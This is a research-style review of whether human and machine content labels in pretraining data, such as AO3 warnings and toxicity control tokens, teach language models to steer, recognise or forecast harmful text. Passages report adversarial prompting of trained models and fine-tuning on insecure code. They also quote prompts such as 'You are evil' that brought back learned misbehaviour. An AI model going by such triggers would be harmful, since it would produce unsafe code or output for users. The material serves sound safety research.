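# Whether Human-Written Content Labels in Pretraining Text Teach Language Models to Anticipate Harm

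## Content labels and what a model could learn from them

A content label is a short statement that accompanies a text and identifies the kind of content in it. Examples include age ratings, trigger warnings on blog posts, and genre tags on amateur fiction. People write these labels to help other readers choose or avoid a text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of web text, some of which still includes its labels. A model trained on thousands of stories labeled "Graphic Depictions of Violence" could in principle learn from the pairing of label and story what such violence looks like in text, and perhaps also learn to expect it a few paragraphs before it occurs.

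Nobody seems to have trained one model on text that keeps people's own labels and another on the same text without them, which would settle the question. The evidence comes from related cases: labels that a program assigned, web addresses that stood in for labels, and classifiers that researchers trained directly on authors' warnings. So it matters a good deal who wrote a label and where it sits relative to the text.

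### Kinds of label

Ratings grade a work by its intensity or by the age of its audience. Pan European Game Information (PEGI), for example, gives computer games an age label of 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18 and adds descriptors such as "Fear" or "Gambling". *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* (Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues, 2022) cites PEGI as one of many schemes that industries built without coordinating. The review collected 2,209 separate warnings from 136 documents and sorted them into 14 categories, including violence, sex and flashing lights.

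A warning names a particular thing that might distress someone. Trigger warnings were first used to help patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, and internet communities then extended them to abuse, discrimination, eating disorders and many other topics, according to *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2023). What counts as a trigger depends on the reader. The same paper gives the example of a sentence about the first animal flight in space, which mentions the death of the dog Laika and so may remind a reader of their own dog's death. Most definitions put the warning at the start of the text, but in practice it sometimes comes later. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* (Paradise Vit and Puzis, 2025) quotes a post on X whose author hopes "it can help others to read it" before adding the hashtags #triggerwarning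 and #miscarriage.

Genre tags describe the kind of story and give only indirect information about harm. "Fluff" is a fan fiction term for a light, comforting story, so a reader who sees it will not expect much gore.

Site-level signals are mostly meant for machines to read. In *SafeSearch and your website*, Google asks site owners to add a "rating" tag with the value "adult" to the code of any explicit page, and to group such pages under their own subdomain or directory if there are many. The tag is only the owner's declaration, and SafeSearch removes every page that carries it, whatever the page contains, according to Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*. Microsoft's *Introduction to Internet Ratings* describes PICS, an earlier standard that allowed a rating label to be placed either in a page's code or on someone else's site.

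Labels are still often published on a different site from the work they describe. On Does the Dog Die, visitors answer questions about films and other works, and *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) counts 6,121 works with a clear yes to "Is there blood/gore". Those answers come from the audience, while author-assigned warnings come from the writer of the work and machine-assigned labels come from a classifier or a language model. A model in training can connect a label with a text only if the two appear together or something else in its training data links them.

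### The header of a work on AO3

The richest public example is Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site where fans publish stories about existing characters and worlds. Each work has a header with the author's labels in it. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* defines the fields that matter here:

| Field | What the author can enter | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | General Audiences; Teen and Up Audiences; Mature; Explicit; Not Rated | Yes, with Not Rated as the default |
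| Archive Warnings | Graphic Depictions of Violence; Major Character Death; Rape/Non-Con; Underage Sex; Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings; No Archive Warnings Apply | Yes, at least one |
| Additional Tags | Anything the author types | No |

The four specific warnings are fixed. Research from before November 2024 uses "Underage" for the last one, which AO3 (2024) renamed that month. The other two options look similar but have nearly opposite meanings. "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" means the author has declined to specify, so the work may contain any of the four. An author might pick it to avoid giving away a death. "No Archive Warnings Apply" means the work contains none of the four, unless it appears with another warning, which then takes precedence.

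A rating reflects how detailed a story's content is, while a warning gives the type of content. An "Explicit" rating alone therefore does not distinguish a long torture scene from a detailed but consensual sex scene, and a story can correctly carry both "Teen and Up Audiences" and "Major Character Death".

All of these labels are weaker evidence of a text's content than they seem. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) explains that ratings and warnings mean "may contain", not "must contain". An author may rate a gentle domestic story "Explicit", and the site will never make anyone remove a warning. Volunteers check a work only after somebody reports it. If a required warning is missing and the author does not fix it, the volunteers add only the non-specific label, so the four specific warnings always come from authors.

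The labels also cover the whole work. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, point out that the data do not show where in a story the violence occurs or how much of it there is. AO3 does not let authors rate chapters separately, so one explicit chapter among many mild ones sets the rating for all of them. This is rather useful for studying anticipation, because a mild first chapter can appear under a header that describes the last one. But AO3 judges only what an author has already posted, so a copy of the site made early in a serial's life may pair its opening with a header that has no warning yet.

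Additional Tags vary the most. Wolska and colleagues found more than nine million distinct ones, including "slow burn" and "blood drinking". Under AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines*, volunteers called tag wranglers pick one canonical tag for a concept and link its variants to it as synonyms, so that a search for the canonical tag also finds works with the variants. Wiegmann and colleagues show an example in which an author's "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)" belongs with the canonical tag "Abuse". But wranglers cannot change what the author typed. The site uses canonical tags in its filters and tag pages, while the story's header keeps the author's wording, so a model trained on the story pages would presumably learn from the author's wording.

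### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model works through them from left to right. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Keskar, McCann and colleagues set out the mathematics in *CTRL* (2019). The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

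p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The bar means "given". The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those factors. This objective treats labels and story text the same way. If an AO3 header survives into the training data, the model is trained to predict the header's tokens and then to use them in predicting what follows.

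### Steering, recognition and forecasting

A model might learn three abilities from labelled stories, and they are easy to confuse. The first is steering, in which a user supplies a label such as "Major Character Death" and the model writes a story in which someone important dies. The second is recognition, in which the model processes a whole story and names the right label. Wolska and colleagues defined this task as assigning a warning to a story if it contains the corresponding trigger. The third is forecasting, which is harder because the model gets only the opening, in which nobody has died, and has to estimate whether somebody will.

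"Anticipating harm" here means forecasting it before the text describes it. A model could be excellent at recognising a murder once it has happened in the text, yet fail to predict it two pages earlier. Steering a model with a label is even further from forecasting, because the user has already told the model what kind of content to produce.

### What the position of a label trains

Where the label sits decides which of these abilities the training exercises most directly. If the label comes first, next-token prediction splits the pair like this:

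p(label, text) = p(label) × p(text | label)

If it comes last, the split is:

p(text, label) = p(text) × p(label | text)

A label before a text thus trains p(text | label), which is steering. The label itself comes out of nowhere, so the most the model can learn about predicting it is how common it is. A label after a text trains p(label | text), which is recognition. The two products describe the same joint probability, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

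p(label | text) ∝ p(label) × p(text | label)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We compute the right-hand side for every possible label, then scale the results so they add up to one.

A model that has learned p(text | label) can steer its writing to match a label, and in principle it can also be used to recognise which label fits a text. Bayes' rule gives the method: someone runs the text through the model once for each label, multiplies each result by a prior (the probability of the label before any text), and compares the products. Learning p(text | label) does not by itself teach the network to carry out this calculation. If a user instead asks for the label after the story, the label follows the text, an order that the model's training may never have contained.

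Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained a language model called CTRL on documents that began with control tokens, short codes that mark a property of the text. Most codes named the text's source, although some gave the star ratings from customers' product reviews. The codes steered what CTRL wrote. Given "Horror" and the opening words "A knife", it wrote about a scream and a spider; given "Reviews" and the same words, it wrote that the knife "does the job well". To infer the most likely source of a passage, Keskar and colleagues had to apply Bayes' rule as a separate procedure. They chose a prior that treated all sources as equally likely, because the true proportions favoured the large sources too heavily. The results were sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum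 for simple explanations.

Long texts make this worse because small errors multiply. If the model's comparison of two labels is off by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the error grows to a factor of about 12 over a 2,500-token story.

There is a consideration on the other side. When no label is present, the ideal prediction of the next token is an average over the labels the text might have had:

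p(next token | opening) = the sum, over all labels, of p(label | opening) × p(next token | opening, label)

The first factor in that sum is a forecast, so training on unlabelled text already pushes a model toward something like forecasting, since a good guess about where the story is heading improves the guess about the next word. A label at the top removes some of that pressure by revealing where the story is heading.

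Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, examined this effect with artificial text and program-generated labels. They used two techniques that recur in this field, loss masking and probing. For loss masking, they put labels in front of the text but left them out of the loss, so the model could use a label to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the label itself. (Masking a label at the very end of a document would make it useless, since no text follows it.) For probing, they froze the finished model, took its internal activations partway through a text, and trained a small classifier to predict the label from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, whether or not the model can state it or uses it. Given only short openings, the probes did worse on models trained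 with labels than on those trained without them. The labels described artificial grammars, so applying the result to human-written warnings about violence is an inference.

### A worked example

Wolska and colleagues found AO3's violence warning on 571,525 of 7,866,512 works, or about 7.3%. A forecaster who hasn't read any of a story would therefore start with odds of 7.3 to 92.7 that it carries the warning.

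Now suppose the story opens with a man sharpening a knife, and suppose that such an opening is four times as likely in a work with the warning as in a work without it. The factor of four is invented for the example. Bayes' rule multiplies the first number in the odds by four, which gives 29.2 to 92.7, and the probability of the warning is

29.2 / (29.2 + 92.7) ≈ 24%

The opening more than triples the probability of the warning, but about three in four stories with such an opening would still lack it. For even odds, the opening would have to be nearly thirteen times as likely in works with the warning as in works without it. A second clue of the same strength, if independent of the first, would raise the probability to 56%. As clues accumulate, the task gradually changes from predicting what will happen in the story to recognizing what the text already shows.

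The remaining 76% also include violent stories. Some of their authors will have chosen not to warn, and AO3 asks for the violence warning only where the violence is graphic and happens "onscreen". Wolska and colleagues say the true share of violent works is therefore unknown. The 24% is a forecast of what the author put in the header, which is a proxy for what happens in the story. Any model that learned from such headers would reproduce the mismatch between the two.

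### Three views

One view is that labels teach models to anticipate harm because they attach a short name to thousands of varied instances, often before the harm appears. A second view is that the text teaches enough by itself, because predicting a story already requires some sense of where it is going, and ordinary writing about books supplies the names. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) argues along these lines that news reports and library debates tie particular titles to categories such as sexual content. A third view is that real labels are too scarce to matter much, or too detached from their text, since many sit in page code, on another site or a hundred thousand words away from the scene they describe. The first two views differ on whether a label adds anything that a model could not learn from the story, and on whether a label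 at the top trains forecasting or makes it unnecessary. The third differs from the first on quantity and distance, so someone who holds it can accept that labels would work if a developer added them on purpose.

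## The case that labels teach models what is harmful

The argument that labels teach a language model to anticipate harm starts from the fact that labels help predict the text that follows them. A story headed "Graphic Depictions of Violence" usually contains more violence than one headed "Fluff". Because models are trained to predict text, they have an incentive to learn what each label implies. Once a model has learned what violent stories look like, that knowledge should help it recognise or anticipate violence in unlabelled text.

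One of these steps can happen without the next. A label might help predict the text but reduce the model's prediction error too little for the model to learn much from it. A model might learn to write violence on request without getting better at recognizing it in someone else's story. Most of the relevant experiments come from work on toxicity, which covers insults, threats, slurs and similar abuse. They provide fairly good evidence that a model can learn to write text that fits a label, much less evidence about recognition, and almost none about forecasting. In most of these experiments, a program assigned the labels.

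### What a label is worth to a model

Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on the gain. Rearranged, it reads

p(text | label) / p(text) = p(label | text) / p(label)

The left side is the factor by which the label raises the probability of the text. On the right, p(label | text) is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1 / p(label). About 7.3% of works on AO3 carry the violence warning, so the warning can make a story at most 1 / 0.073 ≈ 13.7 times as probable. Training loss is a sum of negative log probabilities, so the warning can lower the loss over the whole story by at most log₂ 13.7 ≈ 3.8 bits. If the loss averages three bits per token, a round figure for illustration, a 2,500-token story has a total loss of 7,500 bits, and the warning lowers it by at most 0.05%.

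The ceiling on how much a label can improve prediction is low, but it holds only for an ideal predictor, which infers the kind of story from the text as soon as the text permits. A weaker model keeps missing the clues, so it keeps benefiting from the label, as does a model that reads a story in short fragments. Labeling smaller pieces of text also raises the ceiling, because each label can improve prediction of its own piece. By this measure, a single header on a long novel is about the weakest kind of label, and most of the experiments used stronger ones.

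### Labels that people supplied

CTRL, the Salesforce model with control codes, comes closest to a test with labels from people. It had 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 gigabytes of text. They took the codes from structure already in the text. Amazon reviews came with star ratings, and posts from 45 Reddit communities came with the community's name. Somebody who posts a story to r/nosleep, a forum for frightening tales, has in effect labelled it as horror, and CTRL's code for that forum was "Horror". Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the front of each, so even the middle of a long document had its label. They did not repeat the star ratings for each sequence.

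The ratings still affected the text. With the code for reviews, CTRL generated praise for a hair product when the rating was 5.0 and a review calling a phone case "a complete waste of money" when it was 1.0. The model had learned in pretraining to connect labels from ordinary people with the words that follow them. The evidence consists of printed samples, though, and Keskar and colleagues did not measure how often the text matched the rating.

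*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) tested CTRL, a language model whose training text included Amazon reviews labelled with star ratings, on a different kind of text. The researchers gave CTRL the openings of 50 book chapters and asked people to rate the positivity of its continuations from 1 to 5. The continuations averaged 2.86 with the five-star code and 2.90 with the one-star code, and raters thought about 30% of them resembled Amazon reviews. CTRL had apparently learned how pleased and angry customers write, but not a notion of cheerful and gloomy that carried over to novels. If content warnings behave like star ratings, a model trained on AO3 headers might learn what violence looks like in fan fiction, but the headers might do little to help it recognise violence in a news report or a private message. This is an inference, since the experiment tested star ratings and not content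 warnings.

Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule to rank the likely sources of a passage, which is a direct test of recognition. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." the ranking began with a legal advice forum, followed by forums on personal finance and frugal living. For the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it began with Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. For a sentence about carbohydrates and getting lean, the top three were forums on fitness and dieting. These sensible rankings show that a model trained on p(text | label) can yield p(label | text). But the published test has only nine short passages and no accuracy figure. None of the nine is violent, and neither of the two horror forums in the training data appears among the top three for any of them. The sources differ in topic and style, and those differences may be much easier to detect than the difference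 between a harmless story and a harmful one.

### Toxicity tokens for GPT-2

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested labels for harm itself. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model that was already pretrained, and continued pretraining it on about 150,000 web documents. They put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token in front of a random sample of these documents. The labels came from Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. To check the classifier, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents themselves, and their judgements correlated with its scores at 0.83. The correlation was 0.65 on text written by GPT-2.

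For the test they cut sentences from the web in half and had each model continue the first half 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, with the "nontoxic" token in front where the method used one. They then counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. They compared the control token with several other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic:

| Method | How it works | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
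|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves GPT-2 as it was | 88% | 48% |
| Control token | Labels documents during further pretraining | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | Bans a list of swearwords and slurs | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | Makes words associated with non-toxic text more probable | 80% | 39% |
| Clean text | Continues pretraining on non-toxic documents only | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | Uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations as it writes | 49% | 17% |

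The PPLM figures are not quite comparable, because the method was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt. The control token performed worst of the methods, slightly behind a list of forbidden words. This is initial evidence against the idea that labels teach a model what is harmful. A similar quantity of clean text worked far better.

The design put labels at a disadvantage in some respects. GPT-2 was trained on them only after its initial pretraining, and on a small amount of text. Each label also covered a whole document, although abuse is often confined to a sentence. Korbak and several colleagues changed all of this three years later.

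### A label for every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used feedback from the start of pretraining. Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They used automatic scorers for three kinds of undesirable text. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. A program called Scrubadub counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and other private information. A style checker counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, in each line of code. The "human preferences" in the title are therefore a program's estimates of those preferences. Detoxify was trained on comments that people had rated, while the style checker applies fixed rules.

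Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five objectives that used the scores:

| Objective | What it does with the scores |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest to make up the total |
| Conditional training | Keeps every sentence and puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to give the words of poor sentences a lower probability |
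| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each sentence by the exponential of its score, so poor sentences count for less |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights each sentence by how far its score beats the model's own estimate of that score |

Conditional training used a threshold to choose between the two tokens. For private information and code, the threshold was zero, so one detected breach made the sentence or line "bad". For toxicity it was 0.00056, so a sentence counted as "good" only if Detoxify put the chance of toxicity below about 0.06%. Only around one sentence in twenty scored that low, so "bad" covered a lot of harmless prose and meant something like "not among the safest". Korbak and colleagues also left about 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general ability, presumably because the model then trained on some plain text.

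They found that tokens on single sentences or lines worked substantially better than tokens on whole documents. The ceiling from Bayes' rule may help explain why. One label with two possible values can save an ideal predictor at most one bit per document on average. Their documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, or perhaps 70 sentences. If 5% of sentences are "good", each sentence label can save up to 0.29 bits on average, which adds up to about 20 bits per document. If this is right, much of the method's success came from labelling text more densely than any fan fiction author would.

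### How well it worked

Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity by averaging Detoxify's scores over 4,096 samples from each model. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training with the "good" token in front of each sample. The conditional training score was about thirteen times lower and was still falling when training stopped. Conditional training had the best toxicity score of the five objectives, and only filtering beat it on code style. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining.

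Detoxify both assigned the labels and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning that classifier's quirks. A reader who disagrees with Detoxify's toxicity ratings would find the improvement smaller.

The success of filtering is a further problem for the argument. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, and it works by keeping bad text away from the model. So a model can write clean text because it has seen little else, without having learned what to avoid. In conditional training, the model reads everything, and it tends to write toxic text when given the "bad" token. Its ability to write either kind of text depending on the token is better evidence that it has learned the distinction than its low toxicity score is.

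Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the training methods weakened the models in other ways. They compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on text that GPT-3 had written. Conditional training offered the best balance between low scores and closeness to GPT-3. It slightly beat ordinary pretraining at guessing the last word of a passage, and it came closest to ordinary pretraining on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. It did worse than both ordinary pretraining and filtering at writing programs that work, and its output was somewhat less varied. None of the GLUE tasks measures toxicity, so the GLUE results show only that the labels did little damage to general understanding.

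The models were also tested against another language model, which wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output and refined them over ten rounds. With conditional training, scores for toxicity and private information stayed up to ten times lower than with ordinary pretraining. However, the scores of all the models trained with feedback kept rising each round, with no sign of levelling off.

### Labels early or late

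Models are usually pretrained on raw text and then corrected in a shorter stage called fine-tuning. To compare this with using feedback throughout pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training data and used feedback for the rest. On private information, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered only the last half of the data and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The scores for the two later starts were 1.4 and 1.8 times as bad, a clear difference but smaller than the "two to three times" in the paper's text. The gap was wider under attack. A model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

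This supports the idea that labels have more effect when a model sees them early, which would make labels on web pages more likely to work. But the models that started late also saw fewer labels, so the experiment cannot separate timing from quantity. Adding new tokens to their finished vocabulary also made them noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the shorter run lasted only about 330 million.

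### A forecast that nobody read

Korbak and colleagues did not mask the control tokens out of the loss, so at the end of every sentence the model had to assign probabilities to "good" and "bad" for the next sentence before any of its words had appeared. Pretraining therefore rewarded the model for correctly forecasting harm one sentence ahead, although they did not test the effect of this design choice.

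When Korbak and colleagues sampled from the toxicity and privacy models, they set the probability of both tokens to zero. This makes sense if the aim is clean text, but it discards the model's forecast of whether the next sentence will be bad. Someone could test that forecast by running such a model over unfamiliar documents and comparing its probability for "bad" with the score of each following sentence. Abusive sentences may well cluster, so a model could succeed just by predicting that an abusive passage will stay abusive. It would have to beat that simple rule before anyone could say it anticipates harm. The labels would still come from a machine, and the model would be predicting only one sentence ahead, a much shorter distance than from an AO3 header to a death in the final chapter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) later put a harm token inside unsafe passages and used the model's own probability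 for that token to choose safer continuations.

### PaLM 2

Google used the idea in PaLM 2, a commercial model, in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company obtained good results for toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open collection of training text, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not disclose the threshold, the length of text that it scored or enough about the tokens for others to repeat the work. PaLM 2 suggests that machine-assigned labels were practical at a large scale, but the little that is public does not show whether they improve recognition of harm.

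### Do labels improve recognition?

One study in this line, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), did measure recognition. The researchers, at NVIDIA, trained models on text with plain English labels, such as "This is a toxic post." They used Perspective API to score the text for toxicity in chunks of 2,000 tokens. They labelled 90% of the chunks that scored at least 0.5, which were rare, and 90% of those that scored below 0.1, but none in between. In a second version, the label was a number, "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1". For comparison, they trained a model on data in which clean chunks replaced the toxic ones.

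The sentences worked well for steering. With a non-toxic label in front of the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell by 61% on average, compared with 17% for the model with the toxic chunks replaced. Without the label, the improvement was 54 percentage points smaller. So these models had mainly learned to respond to a label, and their behaviour changed rather little without one. Prabhumoye and colleagues also point out that a toxic label would steer the model toward toxic text.

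In a small side experiment, the researchers replaced the two fixed numbers with Perspective API's exact scores, such as 0.01 or 0.67, and the reduction in toxicity fell from 36% to 7%. A model apparently learns more from a few frequent labels than from many infrequent ones. AO3's fixed warnings resemble the two numbers in this respect, and its millions of free-form tags resemble the exact scores, though a model can learn what words like "blood" and "abuse" mean from other text.

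In the recognition test, each model received 32 posts with the correct answers, then classified new posts by whether they were offensive, whether an insult was intentional, whether the language was lewd and whether the target was a group or an individual. The prompts contained no control labels. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with ordinary pretraining, labels in English raised AUC by 1.3%, numerical labels by 1.4%, and replacing the toxic chunks with clean text by 2.5%.

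A model that had seen none of the most toxic chunks did at least as well as models that had read them with labels attached, which is some evidence against the view that labels teach models to recognise harm. At 8.3 billion parameters, a larger size, the model trained with labels did slightly better, at 12.7% against 11.5%, but this compares only one model of each kind. In another test, Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, and recognition fell by 8%. These results suggest that removing text can harm recognition and that adding labels does not, but they give no clear evidence that the labels themselves made the models better at judging a post.

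### Turning steering into recognition

A model may learn more from labels than it shows when asked directly. Krause and colleagues tested this with smaller models fine-tuned on labelled text. For toxicity, they used a public set of online comments that human raters had labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic". The raters were annotators working for a research project, not the people who wrote the comments.

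The trained model could give the probability of a text under either label. Krause and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to these probabilities after every word of an unfinished text to get the probability of the "toxic" label. This let a model trained only to predict words after a label detect toxicity without further training. The researchers did the calculation for every candidate next token and used the results to guide GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Human raters scored the output for toxicity from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 1.45 to 1.13.

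Because the labels described whole comments, the calculation estimates from a comment's opening what label the finished comment would have. Krause and colleagues used this estimate only to choose the next word and did not report how early in a comment it became reliable. One version of their system sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. Their explanation is that a text can turn toxic at any point until it ends, so ending it is the surest way to keep it non-toxic. They fixed the problem by raising the prior for "non-toxic".

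The same method partly fixed the weakness they had found in CTRL. They trained a model on film reviews labeled positive or negative. When prompted to continue a book, it wrote film reviews more than half the time, and its text scored 3.13 for positivity with the positive label and 2.50 with the negative one. When they used the contrast between the labels to guide GPT-2 XL, the scores were 3.85 and 1.85, and most of the text read like a book. Both labels make the word "cinematic" more likely, so comparing them cancels the film vocabulary and leaves the sentiment. CTRL may therefore have learned something general from the star ratings despite its failure with novels, but mixed it with the habits of reviewers.

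Two findings qualify this evidence. The probabilities worked better after Krause and colleagues adjusted them for the length of the text, since small errors otherwise accumulate. And when they added a second objective that directly rewarded the model for naming the right label, it classified text more accurately on every task they tried but predicted words less well. Ordinary next-token training on text with a label in front therefore doesn't teach the model to recognize the labeled categories as well as it could, and someone outside the model still has to do the Bayes calculation.

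### Learning that a warning comes with harm

To "teach models what is harmful" can mean teaching them that warnings and a certain kind of content occur together, or teaching them that the content is something to avoid. Training a model to predict words rewards it only for learning the first.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on insecure code that was either wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" or presented without warnings, as if it were correct. Given ordinary programming requests, the model produced insecure code in 76.7% of cases after training with warnings and 83.3% after training without them, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning. The rates reported for the training conditions are all multiples of 1/30, so each condition may have had only about thirty outputs. That would be enough to show that the warnings did not prevent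 learning, but far too few to show that they made no difference.

The model trained with warnings included the warning text in all of its outputs, even though about a quarter of them did not contain insecure code. It had learned the warning as part of a template, so the warning did not predict whether the code would be insecure. But every warning in the training set came with insecure code, which gave the model little basis for learning when to omit the warning. A large archive in which some stories carry a warning and similar ones do not would at least provide a contrast to learn from.

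*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related effect in fine-tuning. Models that learned from insecure code under an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" very rarely misbehaved later without that instruction. The bad behaviour returned easily when the prompt included "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code". The instruction had worked as a label, in that the models associated the behaviour with it, but they were responding partly to the topic of coding rather than to what the sentence meant. The researchers wrote these labels for their own purposes, and a model would meet far more varied wording on the web.

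### Machine labels in place of authors' warnings

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that AO3 headers teach a model to anticipate violence. Perspective API and Detoxify score millions of passages by one standard, based only on the text of each passage, whereas authors label a whole work by their own standards, choosing from a short list. Most of the experiments also measured how often a model wrote something toxic, which does not require it to judge a story that someone else has started.

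Defenders can answer the point about steering with some confidence, because GeDi turned a steered model into a detector using only Bayes' rule. Their answer about the source of the labels is weaker. The toxicity classifiers learned from human ratings, so a language model trained on their output does learn indirectly from people. But the classifiers smooth out the disagreements, gaps and private jokes that a model would have to handle in real headers. Success with these tidier labels shows that models can learn what is harmful from labels, but doesn't establish that they do so from labels on the web.

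Human labels, though, have one advantage that these experiments could not reveal. An author's header covers the whole story, so a header above a mild first chapter can reflect a death in the last one. A model that saw many such headers could learn which quiet openings tend to lead to a death. Labels that a classifier assigns to single sentences cannot teach this, because they contain no information about later chapters. It is unclear whether a model would learn it from headers, since each one improves the model's predictions only slightly.

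*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), a note for the open-data group LAION, describes the closest attempt to train a model on human-written labels. It proposes a new kind of training data, modelled on AO3's tags, film ratings and "not suitable for work" notices, in which each document would begin with descriptive tags and a short synopsis. However, a language model, not a person, wrote the tags after reading about 2,000 words of a document. Despite the title, LAION made the released models by fine-tuning existing ones on up to about two million examples. The note shows a chatbot that is helpful or unhelpful according to its tags, but gives no measurements.

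Later research has mostly taken the same approach. *Introspective X Training* (2026) conditions models on quality feedback from another model. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a judge model during training to rate the trained model's proposed continuations, with safety as one of its aims. *Steerable by Design* (2026) returns to conditional pretraining as a way to control what models do.

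## The case that the text itself teaches enough

Harmful text differs from other text in its words, style and subject, and a model has to keep track of all three to predict the next word well. Threats and recipes continue differently, so a model that has predicted enough of both should separate them internally, even without labels. A warning above a violent story would then add little to what the model can learn from the first few pages. People also name harms when they report crimes, review horror films or argue about whether a joke was racist, so a model can learn what "threat" or "gore" means from ordinary sentences about threats and gore.

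Pretraining text contains a lot of this discussion. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni sort three million web pages into harmful pages, pages that discuss harm without promoting it, and safe pages. A third of the pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, which other researchers made by filtering Common Crawl.

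| Source | Harmful pages | Pages that discuss harm |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

In the two filtered collections, about three pages discuss harm for every harmful page, according to machine-assigned labels. Two experts labelled 491 pages as a check. GPT-4 Omni was right about 87% of the pages it called harmful and found 79% of the harmful ones. It did worse on hate and violence, largely because of news pages that report hateful remarks.

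### Asking a model whether a text is harmful

If ordinary text teaches the concept, it should be possible to ask a model about it directly. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did this with GPT-2 and with T5, a family of Google models. They showed a model a sentence, asked "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

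p(threat | text) = p("Yes") / (p("Yes") + p("No"))

Schick and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise harmful text, an ability they called self-diagnosis because GPT-2 had written the sentences. They tested six attributes, including threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. For each one, they used the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. For toxicity, GPT-2 XL's answers correlated with Perspective API's scores at 0.64, about as closely as human judgements did when Gehman and colleagues checked the scores on GPT-2's text.

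The test was easier than it sounds because it used the two ends of the scale and left out most of the doubtful cases in between, and because Schick and colleagues used 2,000 labelled sentences to set the cut-off between yes and no. Perspective API also supplied the correct answers. In a separate check on 100 continuations, human raters found the six attributes just over half as often as the API did.

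Almost all the models did much worse without the words "Question:" and "Answer:" in the prompt. When the researchers asked about "toxic language" without explaining the term, the smaller models fell to chance while the larger ones still did reasonably well. The larger models had apparently learned from general text what people mean by "toxic". T5's developers had dropped every web page that contained a term from a banned list, which included "sex" and "tied up", from its training data. T5 still identified explicit language best despite being trained on relatively little of it, although its advantage may simply come from its size.

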